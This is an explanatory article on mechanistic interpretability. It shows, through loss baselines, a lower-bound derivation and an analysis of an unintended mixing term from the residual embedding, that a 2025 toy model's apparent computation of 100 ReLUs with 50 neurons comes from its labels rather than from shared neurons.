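# Testing a claimed mechanism in a small neural network by removing the term that seems to produce it

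## The claim to be tested: 100 functions from 50 neurons

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that studies the weights and internal activity of trained neural networks to work out which algorithms they carry out. Large networks are hard to analyse, so researchers often train a toy model instead, which is a network small enough to analyse fully, trained on synthetic data and designed to show a single mechanism. To test whether the trained network contains that mechanism, researchers commonly compare losses. The loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct ones, and training aims to reduce it. If the trained network reaches a lower loss than simple alternatives that lack the mechanism, the researchers conclude that the mechanism is at work.

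That conclusion can be wrong, because something else in the set-up may lower the loss. One way to find out is to remove the suspected term and train the network again. A well-documented case is a small network from 2025 that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

### ReLU networks and sparse inputs

The network has one hidden layer. Its input is a list of 100 numbers, $x$. Each hidden neuron multiplies these numbers by weights of its own, adds up the products and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A second set of weights combines the neurons' values into 100 outputs. In symbols,

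$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

Without the ReLU, the two sets of weights would be equivalent to a single matrix and every output would be a linear function of the inputs, so any bend in an output has to come from a neuron. The ReLU of one input has one bend, at zero, and one neuron can reproduce it exactly. Fifty neurons can therefore compute the ReLU of 50 separate inputs without error, and 100 looks like twice as many as the layer can compute.

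Each of the 100 inputs is a feature, meaning an independent quantity with its own output. In the sparse training data, each feature is zero with probability 0.99 and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. On average, one feature is active (nonzero) per sample. About 37% of samples contain no active feature, another 37% contain exactly one, and 26% contain two or more. This sparsity matters because two features that share a neuron will seldom be active together.

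### Superposition, in storage and in computation

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, gives the standard small demonstration. A network of this kind can represent five features in two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon. Reading out one feature then picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. If the features are rarely active together, interference does little harm, and a ReLU at the output can remove much of what remains.

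*Toy Models of Superposition* also considered whether a network can compute with features stored this way. When a network with a ReLU hidden layer had only to reproduce its inputs, the layer brought no benefit. Training made all the adjustable offsets positive, so the neurons behaved linearly and the ReLU did nothing. Elhage and colleagues saw this as a serious weakness of the model and moved on to a task that requires the ReLU, computing the absolute value, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The difficulty is relevant here because training lowers the loss by any available route, whether or not the designer intended it.

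*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact, theoretical account of computation in superposition. It separates computation from mere storage by requiring that superposition be "actively helpful for efficiently accomplishing the task". Its main example is computing the logical AND of every pair in a set of yes-or-no features. The direct solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so 100 features need 4,950 neurons. The paper's construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so that the neuron responds only when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features of a pair estimates the AND of that pair. Other active features can set off some of those neurons by mistake, but with sparse inputs most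 of the neurons stay at zero, and averaging shrinks the error from the rest. When each feature has its own input, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

In that work, a network succeeds only if every output is within a small error ε of the right answer on every permitted input. Most toy models instead minimise a squared error averaged over random samples. This is a weaker standard, because a network can be badly wrong about some features if it is right often enough elsewhere.

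In Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the theory from logic gates to whole small networks packed into a larger one. According to an August 2025 notice on the post, part of their mathematics was wrong, though they judged that the broad conclusions survived. The corrected sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, defines computation in superposition as representing features in superposition and performing more computations with them than the network has neurons. Here, that means computing more non-linear functions than there are neurons by sharing neurons among sparse features.

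Nothing in the theory rules this out. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit proved that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing m features requires at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. For large m, this is far fewer than one neuron per feature. But existence proofs do not show whether ordinary training finds such solutions. Hänni and colleagues gave an indirect reason for optimism by proving that a linear readout can already recover all the pairwise ANDs from sufficiently wide networks with random weights. A trained network that visibly computed in superposition would be more direct evidence, and for a time the compressed computation model seemed to be one.

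### The compressed computation model

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built the model to test attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method they had devised at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, ideally one component for each mechanism. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Testing such a method requires networks whose mechanisms are known beforehand. When Apollo Research announced the paper, it described its three toy models as cases where "the ground truth decomposition of the network algorithm is known".

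In the first of these, the network stores more features than it has dimensions. The second was meant to supply the computational counterpart, on the ground that networks trained on realistic tasks may often perform more computations than they have neurons. The third spreads the same kind of computation over two layers. Braun and colleagues called the phenomenon in the second model "compressed computation". (The label also appears in the title of *Compressed Computation* (2025), a separate paper about a toy model of the pairwise AND task.)

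An input passes through the model in four steps:

1. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ turns the 100 input numbers into a vector in a space of 1,000 dimensions, giving each feature a random direction of length one.
2. Fifty ReLU neurons take their inputs from this space through trainable weights $W_{\text{in}}$, and write their results back into it through trainable weights $W_{\text{out}}$.
3. A residual connection, a path that bypasses the neurons, adds the original vector to what they have written.
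4. The transpose of $W_E$ converts the sum into 100 outputs.

If $h = W_E\,x$ stands for the vector from step 1, the whole function is

$$\hat{y} = W_E^{\top}\left(h + W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,h)\right),$$

and the target for each output is $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. The "100 functions" are thus one function, applied separately to each of 100 inputs. The two halves of the target match the two paths through the network. The residual connection delivers an approximate copy of $x_i$ without any training, which leaves the neurons to supply $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$. The copy is slightly noisy, because random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly but not exactly perpendicular.

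A space of 1,000 dimensions can easily hold 100 features, so the only bottleneck is the layer of 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues kept $W_E$ fixed to simplify training and make the best one-neuron-per-feature solution easier to calculate. They trained the rest of the network on mean squared error, in batches of 2,048 samples where each feature was active with probability 0.01.

### The evidence, and the authors' own doubts

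The network had to beat a naive baseline, which computes the ReLU perfectly for 50 features, using one neuron for each, and doesn't compute it for the other 50. Such comparisons use the loss per feature, which is the mean squared error divided by the probability p that a feature is active. Without the division, sparser data would lower the loss automatically, since inactive features are easy to get right. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, report a naive loss per feature of 0.0833, the average of zero for the 50 features that have neurons and about 0.167 for the others. The trained network reaches about 0.06, more than a quarter lower.

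The second piece of evidence comes from the weights and the responses they produce. Braun and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution to each feature by multiplying how strongly the neuron responds to that feature by how strongly it affects the matching output. In a naive network, each of 50 features would have one large contribution from a single neuron, and the remaining features would have none. In the trained network, several neurons contributed to a feature, and the same neurons also helped compute other features.

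Braun and colleagues then switched on one input at a time. With input 42 set to 1, output 42 was about 1.6 instead of the correct 2.0. The residual connection supplies roughly 1 of that, so the neurons contributed about 0.6 of the 1 needed from them. A naive network would return 2.0 for half the features and 1.0 for the other half. The trained network fell short on all of them by similar amounts, and the response curves for all 100 inputs nearly coincided when overlaid. They attributed the shortfall to the squared-error loss, because larger output weights would bring output 42 closer to 2.0 but raise the loss overall.

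From this they concluded that the network computes more functions than it has neurons. They treated this as a property of the model and then asked whether the decomposition method can recover the 100 computations. Apollo Research's announcement makes the claim just as directly, listing "a toy model that implements more computations than it has neurons".

Computation in superposition should depend heavily on sparsity, because sharing neurons fails once many features are active together. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network's solutions depended on sparsity less than this, which would make compressed computation and computation in superposition "subtly distinct phenomena". Their experiments on the question proved more complicated than expected and did not settle it, so they chose a separate name to avoid confusion. This particular doubt has since weakened. Bhagat and colleagues,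 who include Stefan Heimersheim from the original team, point out that the first results came from evaluating each network only at the sparsity of its training data. When they varied training and evaluation sparsity separately, networks trained on sparse inputs did well on sparse inputs and worse on dense ones, as one would expect of shared neurons.

Braun and colleagues were less suspicious of the residual connection. With a single input switched on, the outputs for the other 99 features should be zero, but they were slightly off. The team checked whether this noise came from the neurons or from the imperfect copy on the residual path, and found that most of it came from the neurons. They had chosen a width of 1,000 partly to keep the copy's noise small, and partly because the trained network beat the naive baseline at that width, while narrower versions had more interference and performed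 worse. They disclose this, but it makes the low loss weaker evidence than it would have been if they had chosen the width without regard to the result.

The claim could still hold even if the residual connection played some part in the outcome. The noise it introduces might have helped the network find a good solution during training, while the solution's low loss came from shared neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later tested this hypothesis directly.

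### From a lower loss to a mechanism

Tests of such claims often use baselines, ablations and controls. A baseline is the result of a simpler alternative, which shows how much one can achieve without the supposed mechanism. An ablation removes one part of a network, its data or its objective to see what depends on that part. A control repeats the experiment and changes only the suspected factor.

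The original experiment compared the trained network with a baseline that gives each feature its own neuron. The baseline can serve only 50 features, at a loss of 0.0833. The trained network has a loss near 0.06 and treats all 100 features alike, so the original argument was that it must be computing 100 ReLUs by sharing 50 neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes the 2025 paper as taking the lower loss as evidence that the network computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons.

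The argument requires that sharing neurons to compute ReLUs be the only way to get the loss below 0.0833 on this task. The baseline cannot establish this because it is just one of many alternatives. If the task rewards something besides the 100 ReLUs, the network can lower its loss without computing the ReLUs any better. The even weights don't settle the question either, since any solution that treats the features equally would produce them, whatever it computes.

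## Setting the baselines and the lowest loss any network could reach

A loss below 0.0833 would be good evidence of shared neurons if no network with separate neurons could get below that figure. To check this, it helps to know the loss of a network that does nothing, the loss of other simple networks, and the lowest loss that any network with 50 neurons could reach. These can all be calculated without training, but they depend on the labels. The calculations below assume the clean task, in which the label for output $i$ is only ReLU($x_i$). The 2025 model's labels also include a copy of $x_i$, but if the residual connection supplies that copy exactly, the neurons only have to do the clean task.

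### The do-nothing and naive baselines

Active features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the ReLU removes the negative half, so the average square of the target is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\text{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx=\frac{1}{2}\int_{0}^{1}x^2\,dx=\frac{1}{6}.$$

A network that always returns zero for an output has an average squared error of 1/6 when the feature is active and no error when it is inactive. Its mean squared error on that output is therefore $p/6$, and dividing by $p$ gives the do-nothing baseline, a loss per feature of 1/6, or about 0.167. A network with a higher loss would do better with all its output weights set to zero.

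The naive baseline is half of this, 1/12 (about 0.0833), because the naive network makes no error on half the outputs. Neither baseline depends on $p$. Each additional neuron with its own feature would lower the loss by 1/600, so a naive network would need 64 neurons to match the trained network's loss of about 0.06.

### The naive network with an offset

Many networks add a trainable constant, called a bias, to each output. The compressed computation model has no biases, although they would help with the ignored features. A ReLU is never negative, and the target for an ignored output averages $p/4$, so always outputting $p/4$ gives a lower squared error than always outputting zero.

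Bhagat and colleagues suspected that networks trained on dense inputs had learned to approximate the missing bias. The neurons that serve the first 50 features never have negative outputs. If each of them also feeds a small positive amount into every ignored output, and many features are active at once, these amounts add up to a nearly constant value. To test this idea, they built a network by hand that gives 50 features a neuron each and uses a single weight for all the connections from those neurons to the ignored outputs. They tuned that weight for each value of $p$.

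On dense inputs, the hand-built network matched or beat the networks they trained on the clean task. They concluded that a simple bias term explains the dense solution, which is otherwise of little interest. When $p$ was 0.1 or lower, they found no offset that improved on the naive baseline.

A direct calculation agrees with this almost completely. With the best choice of the shared weight, the offset lowers the loss per feature by

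$$\frac{25\,p^2}{256\left(\frac{1}{6}+\frac{49p}{16}\right)}.$$

This is never exactly zero, but it is about 2.5% of the naive loss at $p = 0.1$ and about 0.06% at $p = 0.01$. The offset fails on sparse inputs because the sum of the 50 neurons is a poor substitute for a constant. The sum is zero in most samples, and in the rest it usually reflects one feature unrelated to the ignored outputs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, used the same kind of network as a baseline at $p = 0.02$ and reported an L4 loss about 7% below that of the naive baseline. L4 loss is the mean fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight than squared error does. In squared error, the gain at that sparsity is only about 0.2%, so a baseline has to be recalculated whenever the loss function changes.

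### A floor under every network with 50 neurons

A lower bound on the loss can rule out a better network that nobody has thought of, which adding baselines one at a time can never do. The derivation below does not come from the papers on the model, but it uses only standard linear algebra and has a close precedent. *Autoencoders reloaded* (Bourlard and Kabil, 2022) describes an older proof by Bourlard and Kamp about autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their own input. The proof shows that an autoencoder with one hidden layer can at best match principal component analysis, a linear method of compression, even if its hidden units are non-linear. The same reasoning works when the targets are ReLUs of the inputs.

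1. The network's 100 outputs are a weighted sum of 50 vectors, one for each neuron. These are the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$. Every answer the network can give therefore lies in a space $V$ of at most 50 dimensions, inside the 100-dimensional space of possible answers. The ReLUs determine where in $V$ an answer falls, but they cannot move it out of $V$.
2. The point in $V$ closest to the correct answer $y$ is its perpendicular projection, $Py$. The squared error on any sample is therefore at least $\|y-Py\|^2$.
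3. Let $S$ be the second-moment matrix of the labels, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of $y_i y_j$. Its eigenvectors are 100 perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average square of the correct answer along one of them. The average of $\|y-Py\|^2$ is smallest when $V$ covers the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues. The total squared error is then the sum of the 50 smallest eigenvalues, and no network can do better.

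On the clean task these eigenvalues are easy to find. The diagonal entries of $S$ are $p/6$, as calculated above. Different features are independent, and each target averages $p/4$, so every other entry is $p^2/16$. A matrix of this form has 99 equal eigenvalues of $p/6-p^2/16$. The remaining eigenvalue is larger and belongs to the direction in which all outputs rise together. The 50 smallest eigenvalues therefore add up to $50(p/6-p^2/16)$. Dividing by the 100 outputs and by $p$ gives

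$$\text{loss per feature}\;\geq\;\frac{1}{12}-\frac{p}{32}.$$

At $p = 0.01$ the lower bound on the loss is 0.0830, about 0.4% below the naive baseline. The bound holds for every choice of weights, so changing the optimiser, the training length or the starting point cannot bring the loss below it. Adding layers before the 50 neurons cannot do so either, because the first step of the derivation holds however the neurons get their values. The bound also applies with the original model's random embedding, since the neurons' joint contribution still has at most 50 dimensions.

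Biases would make the lowest possible loss easy to reach without lowering it. A naive network that adds the constant $p/4$ to its 50 ignored outputs reaches it exactly, with a loss of $1/12-p/32$. So with biases, the best possible network on this task doesn't have to share any neurons.

The table compares the calculated losses per feature at several sparsities.

| $p$ | Do-nothing | Naive | Naive plus best offset | Floor |
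|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0830 |
| 0.1 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.0813 | 0.0802 |
| 0.2 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.0783 | 0.0771 |
| 0.5 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.0690 | 0.0677 |
| 1 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.0531 | 0.0521 |

At every value of $p$, the offset network's loss is within 2% of the lowest loss any network could reach. This explains why Bhagat and colleagues' trained networks did not beat the offset network on dense inputs.

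The trained network's loss of about 0.06 is more than a quarter below the floor, the lowest loss possible on the clean task, so computing 100 ReLUs well cannot explain it, and the original inference was flawed. The neurons must also have lowered the loss by doing something else. An additional term in the labels would change $S$ and therefore the floor.

### Why shared neurons do no better

Many networks with shared neurons perform exactly as well as the naive network on this task, so a floor this close to the naive baseline doesn't mean that such networks perform badly.

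The simplest example pairs up the features. Each neuron computes ReLU($x_1+x_2$) for its two features and sends half of the result to each output. If only the first feature is active, with a positive value $x$, both outputs are $x/2$. The first is too low by $x/2$ and the second too high by $x/2$, so the squared errors add up to $x^2/2$. The naive network has a squared error of zero for half the features and $x^2$ for the other half, which also averages $x^2/2$. If we include the rare samples in which both features of a pair are active, the paired network's loss per feature is $1/12-p/96$, very slightly below the naive baseline.

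This network cannot distinguish which feature of a pair is active, but it would pass the informal tests from the 2025 argument. It treats all 100 features alike, its response curves coincide when overlaid, and its loss is just below 0.0833.

In a July 2026 post about squared error in toy models, Linda and Phil studied a simpler problem of the same kind. There are $T$ features and $D$ neurons, with $T$ larger than $D$. Exactly one feature is active in each sample, with the value 1, and the network must recover all $T$ values by a linear readout of its neurons. The floor argument applies here too. Each feature is active with probability $1/T$ and no two are ever active together, so all the eigenvalues of $S$ equal $1/T$. The total squared error is at least

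$$\frac{T-D}{T}.$$

Linda and Phil calculated the loss for three ways of encoding the features:

- If $D$ features have a neuron each and the network ignores the rest, it makes an error of 1 whenever an ignored feature is active. This happens with probability $(T-D)/T$.
- If every feature has one neuron but several features share it, the network cannot tell those features apart. Its best answer is $D/T$ for each of them, and the total error is again $(T-D)/T$.
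- If the features have overlapping directions, the best arrangement for three features in two dimensions points them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The readout does best when scaled to two thirds of full strength. The active output is then too low by 1/3 and the other two are off by 1/3 each, for a total squared error of 1/3. Four features at the corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions give 1/4. Both results equal $(T-D)/T$.

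They conjectured that the tie holds for every encoding that uses all the neurons and has the best possible readout. The floor argument proves this. For any encoding that uses all $D$ dimensions, the best linear readout projects the correct answer onto a $D$-dimensional space. This projection always loses $T-D$ of the $T$ dimensions, and here every dimension contributes equally to the error, so all such encodings have the same loss.

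The result carries over to the ReLU task if only one feature is active at a time. Any non-negative input weights that use all 50 dimensions, combined with the best output weights, give a loss per feature of exactly 1/12. The naive and paired networks both belong to this large family, and most of the others spread each feature over many neurons.

The condition about the readout matters, since a shared encoding can lose to the naive one merely because its readout is badly tuned. A reader commenting on Bhagat and colleagues' post estimated that, with 100 features and 50 neurons, random overlapping directions give a squared error of about 0.67 per active feature, compared with 0.5 for dedicated neurons on sparse inputs. Linda and Phil also found random directions to be worse, and suggested this was because they had used one common scale for all the readouts, when crowded features need a weaker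 readout than isolated ones.

Another way to see the tie is to follow the interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a short proof of a related bound for any linear readout of $F$ features from $d$ dimensions. If the readout returns every feature at full strength, the average squared leakage from one feature into another is at least

$$\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}.$$

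For 100 features in 50 dimensions, the average squared overlap between two features is at least 1/99. An active feature leaks into 99 other outputs, so its total squared leakage is at least 1 on average, which equals the loss from ignoring the feature completely. Halving the readout reduces this minimum leakage to 1/4 but adds a squared shortfall of 1/4 on the active output. The total is 1/2, the same as the naive network's average.

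This accounting also explains how superposition can be useful without lowering the squared error. A leak of about 0.1 on each of 99 outputs is harmless if later layers depend only on whether a feature is on, because a threshold can remove it. The constructions of Hänni and colleagues require only that each output be within a small error of the right answer, which can be true even when many outputs are slightly wrong. The squares of those small errors still add up to the same total as the square of one large error.

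Squared error therefore cannot be used to detect computation in superposition on the clean task, however the network is trained. Training could still produce a solution with shared neurons, but its loss would be almost the same as that of a network with separate neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that once the labels contain only the ReLUs, any substantial improvement over the naive baseline must come from superposition. With squared error, no substantial improvement is possible because the lowest loss any network could reach is too close to that baseline.

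A loss close to the lower bound is also weak evidence that a trained network learned an efficient arrangement, because an unstructured one does equally well. Borobia and colleagues generated random codes and found that, with the best readout, the codes' leakage was within 0.05% of the minimum.

### Scoring each network only at its training sparsity

The offset and the floor depend on $p$, so a loss means little without the sparsity at which it was measured. Braun and colleagues scored each network only at its training sparsity, so their early sparsity results were misleading.

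When Bhagat and colleagues varied training and scoring sparsity separately, they found two solutions. Networks trained with $p$ below about 0.05 responded similarly to all 100 features. Those trained with $p$ above about 0.2 mostly assigned half the features one neuron each and barely responded to the others. Each type beat the naive baseline on the kind of input it had trained on. Very sparse training data contain many empty samples, so the team trained every network on 10,000 non-empty batches to keep the comparison fair.

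Scoring every network at every sparsity shows where each solution stops working. Scoring each network only at the sparsity it was trained on gives just one point from each of these curves. A line through those points hides the switch from one solution to the other and makes the loss seem to depend little on sparsity.

At $p = 0.5$, the offset network's loss is 17% below the naive baseline, even though each of its 50 features has its own neuron. A researcher who compared a network trained on dense data with the fixed figure of 0.0833 could mistake that gain for extra computation. A fair comparison uses the offset network and the floor at the same $p$.

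### Scoring only the active outputs

A loss can also mislead by leaving out some of the outputs. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a network without a ReLU to pass 100 features through a two-dimensional bottleneck. Each sample had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1, and the other features could appear with values of up to 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target's output. They then switched on one feature at a time and checked whether its output was the highest of the 100. In the example they show, 31 features passed this test, and with sparser data they could easily get more than 50.

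They had spent about 30 hours on the work and presented it as tentative. They aimed to show that superposition can occur in a linear model if the loss tolerates interference, whereas Elhage and colleagues had said that it does not occur in linear models.

Two readers objected that the new loss made the task too easy. One said that researchers at Apollo had tried almost the same loss while working on their decomposition method, and had always found that ignoring inactive features made the task unrealistically easy. The network must not only store many features but also read them out with little interference. The other reader said the directions were so close together that neighbouring features would falsely appear active, which an ordinary reconstruction loss would penalize.

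Roe agreed that the experiment worked because it scored only the target, but thought that real models might have effective ways of handling a lot of interference. The post also notes that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, uses only the probability assigned to the correct class. This is only partly like scoring the target alone, because that probability depends on all the outputs, and a wrong output with a high value still raises the loss.

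Scoring only the active outputs can hide large errors. In an extreme case on the ReLU task, a network has a single neuron that adds up all 100 inputs, applies the ReLU and sends the result to every output. When exactly one feature is active, that feature's output is always correct, so the network gets a perfect score on all 100 functions. But the other 99 outputs repeat the same value when they should be zero. Including them raises the loss per feature to 16.5, which is 99 times the do-nothing baseline.

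A milder version of the problem affects one of the charts in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's paper. The chart compares networks trained with different losses by plotting each feature's squared error only on samples where that feature is positive. The do-nothing error on those samples is 1/3 instead of 1/6, because the negative half is excluded. The networks trained with the L4 loss appear far below the baselines, but the chart leaves out interference on inactive outputs. At the $p = 0.02$ used in the paper, the floor is 0.0827, so in total squared error, interference must cancel almost everything these networks gain on the active outputs. The paper's separate comparison of L4 losses averages over all outputs and does not have this problem.

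## Finding an unintended term in the training target

The calculations so far assumed that the residual connection gives each output an exact copy of its input. The real copy also contains a little of every other input. In an appendix, Braun and colleagues split the output into a part from the residual path, which they called a "noisy identity", and a part from the neurons, but they did not subtract the residual part from the target. Bhagat and colleagues did so in a June 2025 post and found that the neurons had been learning a different task from the intended one.

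### Subtracting the residual path

The embedding $W_E$ has 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and each column is a unit vector giving one feature's direction. The product $W_E^{\top}W_E$ is a 100 × 100 matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the directions of features $i$ and $j$. Bhagat and colleagues use this order in their derivation but write $W_E W_E^{\top}$ in their main text, which gives the same matrix if the directions are rows instead of columns.

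The derivation has three steps.

1. Multiply out the model's formula, so that the two paths appear as separate terms:

$$\hat{y} = W_E^{\top}W_E\,x + W_E^{\top}W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}W_E\,x).$$

2. Merge the fixed embedding into the trainable weights. Let $A = W_{\text{in}}W_E$, which has 50 rows and 100 columns, and $B = W_E^{\top}W_{\text{out}}$, which has 100 rows and 50 columns. The neurons' contribution becomes $B\,\text{ReLU}(A\,x)$, the formula of a plain network with no embedding and no residual connection.

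3. Subtract the residual path from the target. What remains is what the neurons must supply:

$$x + \text{ReLU}(x) - W_E^{\top}W_E\,x = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^{\top}W_E.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and $M$ is the mixing matrix. The label for output $i$ is ReLU($x_i$) plus a sum of the other inputs weighted by row $i$ of $M$. On every sample, the original model's error equals the plain network's error on this mixed task.

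The two models can also compute the same functions. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a combination of the others. So for any $A$ and $B$, there are weights $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ that produce them, and the lowest possible loss is the same for both models.

### Three features in two dimensions

A smaller embedding makes the extra term easy to see. Suppose that three features share a plane and their directions point at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The dot product of any two directions is −½, so

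$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table gives the target, the residual path's output and the remainder for three inputs.

| Input | Target | Residual path | Left for the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, ½, ½) |
| (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, ½, ½) | (0, −½, −½) |
| (0.8, −0.4, 0) | (1.6, −0.4, 0) | (1, −0.8, −0.2) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) |

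With the input (−1, 0, 0), all three ReLUs are zero, so the neurons would not need to output anything on the clean task. On the mixed task, they must output −½ in two places to cancel what has leaked through the embedding.

Each remainder is half the absolute value of the feature's own input plus half the sum of all three inputs. That sum is the same for every output, so the task now includes a component that a few neurons can supply to all the outputs at once. A plain network could compute the sum with just two neurons, since $\text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(-s) = s$.

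This example also shows where the equivalence with a plain network can fail. The three directions add up to zero, so the input (1, 1, 1) produces the same embedded vector as (0, 0, 0), and neurons that read the embedding cannot detect the sum. The subtraction is still correct, but a plain network trained on these labels could do things the embedded one cannot. In 1,000 dimensions the features do not cancel this way.

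### The size of the mixing matrix

Every direction has length one, so its dot product with itself is 1 and the diagonal of $M$ is zero. The other entries are dot products of random directions with the sign reversed. They average zero, with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.032.$$

The unintended term is about a fifth as large as the intended one, measured by their contributions to the mean squared label. An active feature adds little to any one of the 99 other labels compared with a ReLU whose value can reach 1, but the squares of those additions sum to about $99/1000$ of $x^2$. Since $x^2$ averages 1/3 for an active feature, mixing contributes about 0.033 per active feature, while the ReLU contributes 0.167.

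A naive network that ignores $M$ would therefore have a loss per feature of about 0.083 + 0.033 = 0.116 on the mixed task. Bhagat and colleagues note that their figure of 0.0833 holds only for clean labels and that a naive solution would need adjusting for mixed ones. They kept 0.0833 as a reference line and did not calculate the adjustment.

The embedding could have used exactly perpendicular directions instead of random ones, since a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for 100 of them, and $M$ would then have been zero. With random directions, a wider space would make the entries of $M$ smaller but not zero. At 10,000 dimensions, their standard deviation would be 0.01.

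### Why "noise" is a misleading word

The extra term in the labels, $Mx$, is an exact linear function of the input, so a network can learn it like any other function. The entries of $M$ are random, but they are drawn only once, before training begins, so the same input always has the same label. Bhagat and colleagues describe the labels as noisy and call $Mx$ a noise term, but the summary of their workshop paper describes it better, as an "unintended mixing matrix in the labels".

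Ordinary label noise would have raised the loss instead of lowering it. If each sample had fresh random additions of the same size, no network could predict them, so every network's loss would rise by about 0.033 and the lowest possible loss would rise from 0.083 to 0.116. A researcher who thinks of the term as noise will therefore expect it to hurt the network and see no reason to suspect that it produces a low loss.

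Braun and colleagues checked the stray signal in the outputs by comparing only the size of each path's contribution. This check could not show whether the neurons had learned to respond to the errors on the residual path.

### How a more complicated task can be easier

In a comment on Bhagat and colleagues' post, a reader wrote that making up for the mess left by the embedding "actually makes the problem easier", even though it seems to make the neurons' task harder than just computing the ReLUs. The team agreed in a reply, provided that the mess comes from the residual stream, so that it includes $x$.

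The lower bound from the previous section makes this exact. The following calculation is not in the papers on the model. It starts from the fact that half of every ReLU is linear:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 |x|.$$

The mixed label is therefore $\tfrac12|x| + (\tfrac12 I + M)\,x$. On the clean task, the linear part has a strength of ½ in every direction of the output space. The mixing matrix makes some directions stronger and others weaker. $M$ is symmetric, so it has 100 perpendicular eigenvectors, and along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ the strength becomes $\tfrac12 + \lambda$. For sparse inputs, the mean squared label along that direction, divided by $p$, is

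$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac12 + \lambda\right)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the mean squared label is 1/6, as on the clean task. For 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the eigenvalues of $M$ lie between about −0.73 and 0.53, by the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices. The entries of $M$ are small, but together they have a large effect along certain directions. Over this range of eigenvalues, the mean squared label varies from 0.083, where $\lambda$ is −½ and the linear part vanishes, to about 0.44.

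Fifty neurons can cover only 50 of the 100 directions. On the clean task, the choice of directions hardly matters, but on the mixed task a network can cover the strong directions and leave out the weak ones. Averaging over the eigenvalues gives a lowest possible loss per feature of about 0.057 on the mixed task, down from 0.083 on the clean task, even though the labels are larger overall.

The trained network's loss of about 0.06 is just above this new floor. The condition in the team's reply also follows, because an addition unrelated to $x$ would be unpredictable, and the network would gain nothing by covering the directions where the addition was strong.

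### Checking the simplified model against the original

The algebra proves that the two models have the same possible losses, but not that training finds the same solution in both, because an optimiser takes different steps when it adjusts $A$ and $B$ directly than when it adjusts $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ behind an embedding. Bhagat and colleagues therefore trained the plain network as well. They generated a random embedding, calculated $M$ from it and held $M$ fixed while training $A$ and $B$.

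They compared three things with the original results:

- The loss on sparse inputs was again below the naive baseline. When they scored each network only at its training sparsity, they recovered the pattern that Braun and colleagues had seen.
- With one input switched on at a time, all 100 features gave similar responses.
- Several neurons again contributed to every feature. Together they supplied around 70% of the full ReLU, compared with about 60% for input 42 in the original model.

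The original post fairly describes this as a reproduction of the qualitative results. Because the losses are equivalent by construction, small differences between the two trained networks would not matter much, but with a large difference, removing $M$ from the plain network would have revealed little about the original. The match was close enough to proceed, and removing $M$ eliminated the advantage over the naive baseline.

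### A procedure for other toy models

The same steps apply to any toy model with parts that training does not change.

1. List every fixed part. This includes embeddings, skip connections and output maps, and also the labels, the distribution of the inputs and the way the loss weights different errors.
2. Write the output as a sum of paths, and separate the paths that contain no trainable weights.
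3. Subtract those paths from the target. The remainder is what the trainable part must output. If it differs from the intended function, calculate the size of the difference over all outputs together, since individual entries can be deceptively small.
4. Build a simplified model with the remainder as its label. Check that it can compute the same functions as the original, then train it and compare losses, responses and weights. Only then start removing terms.

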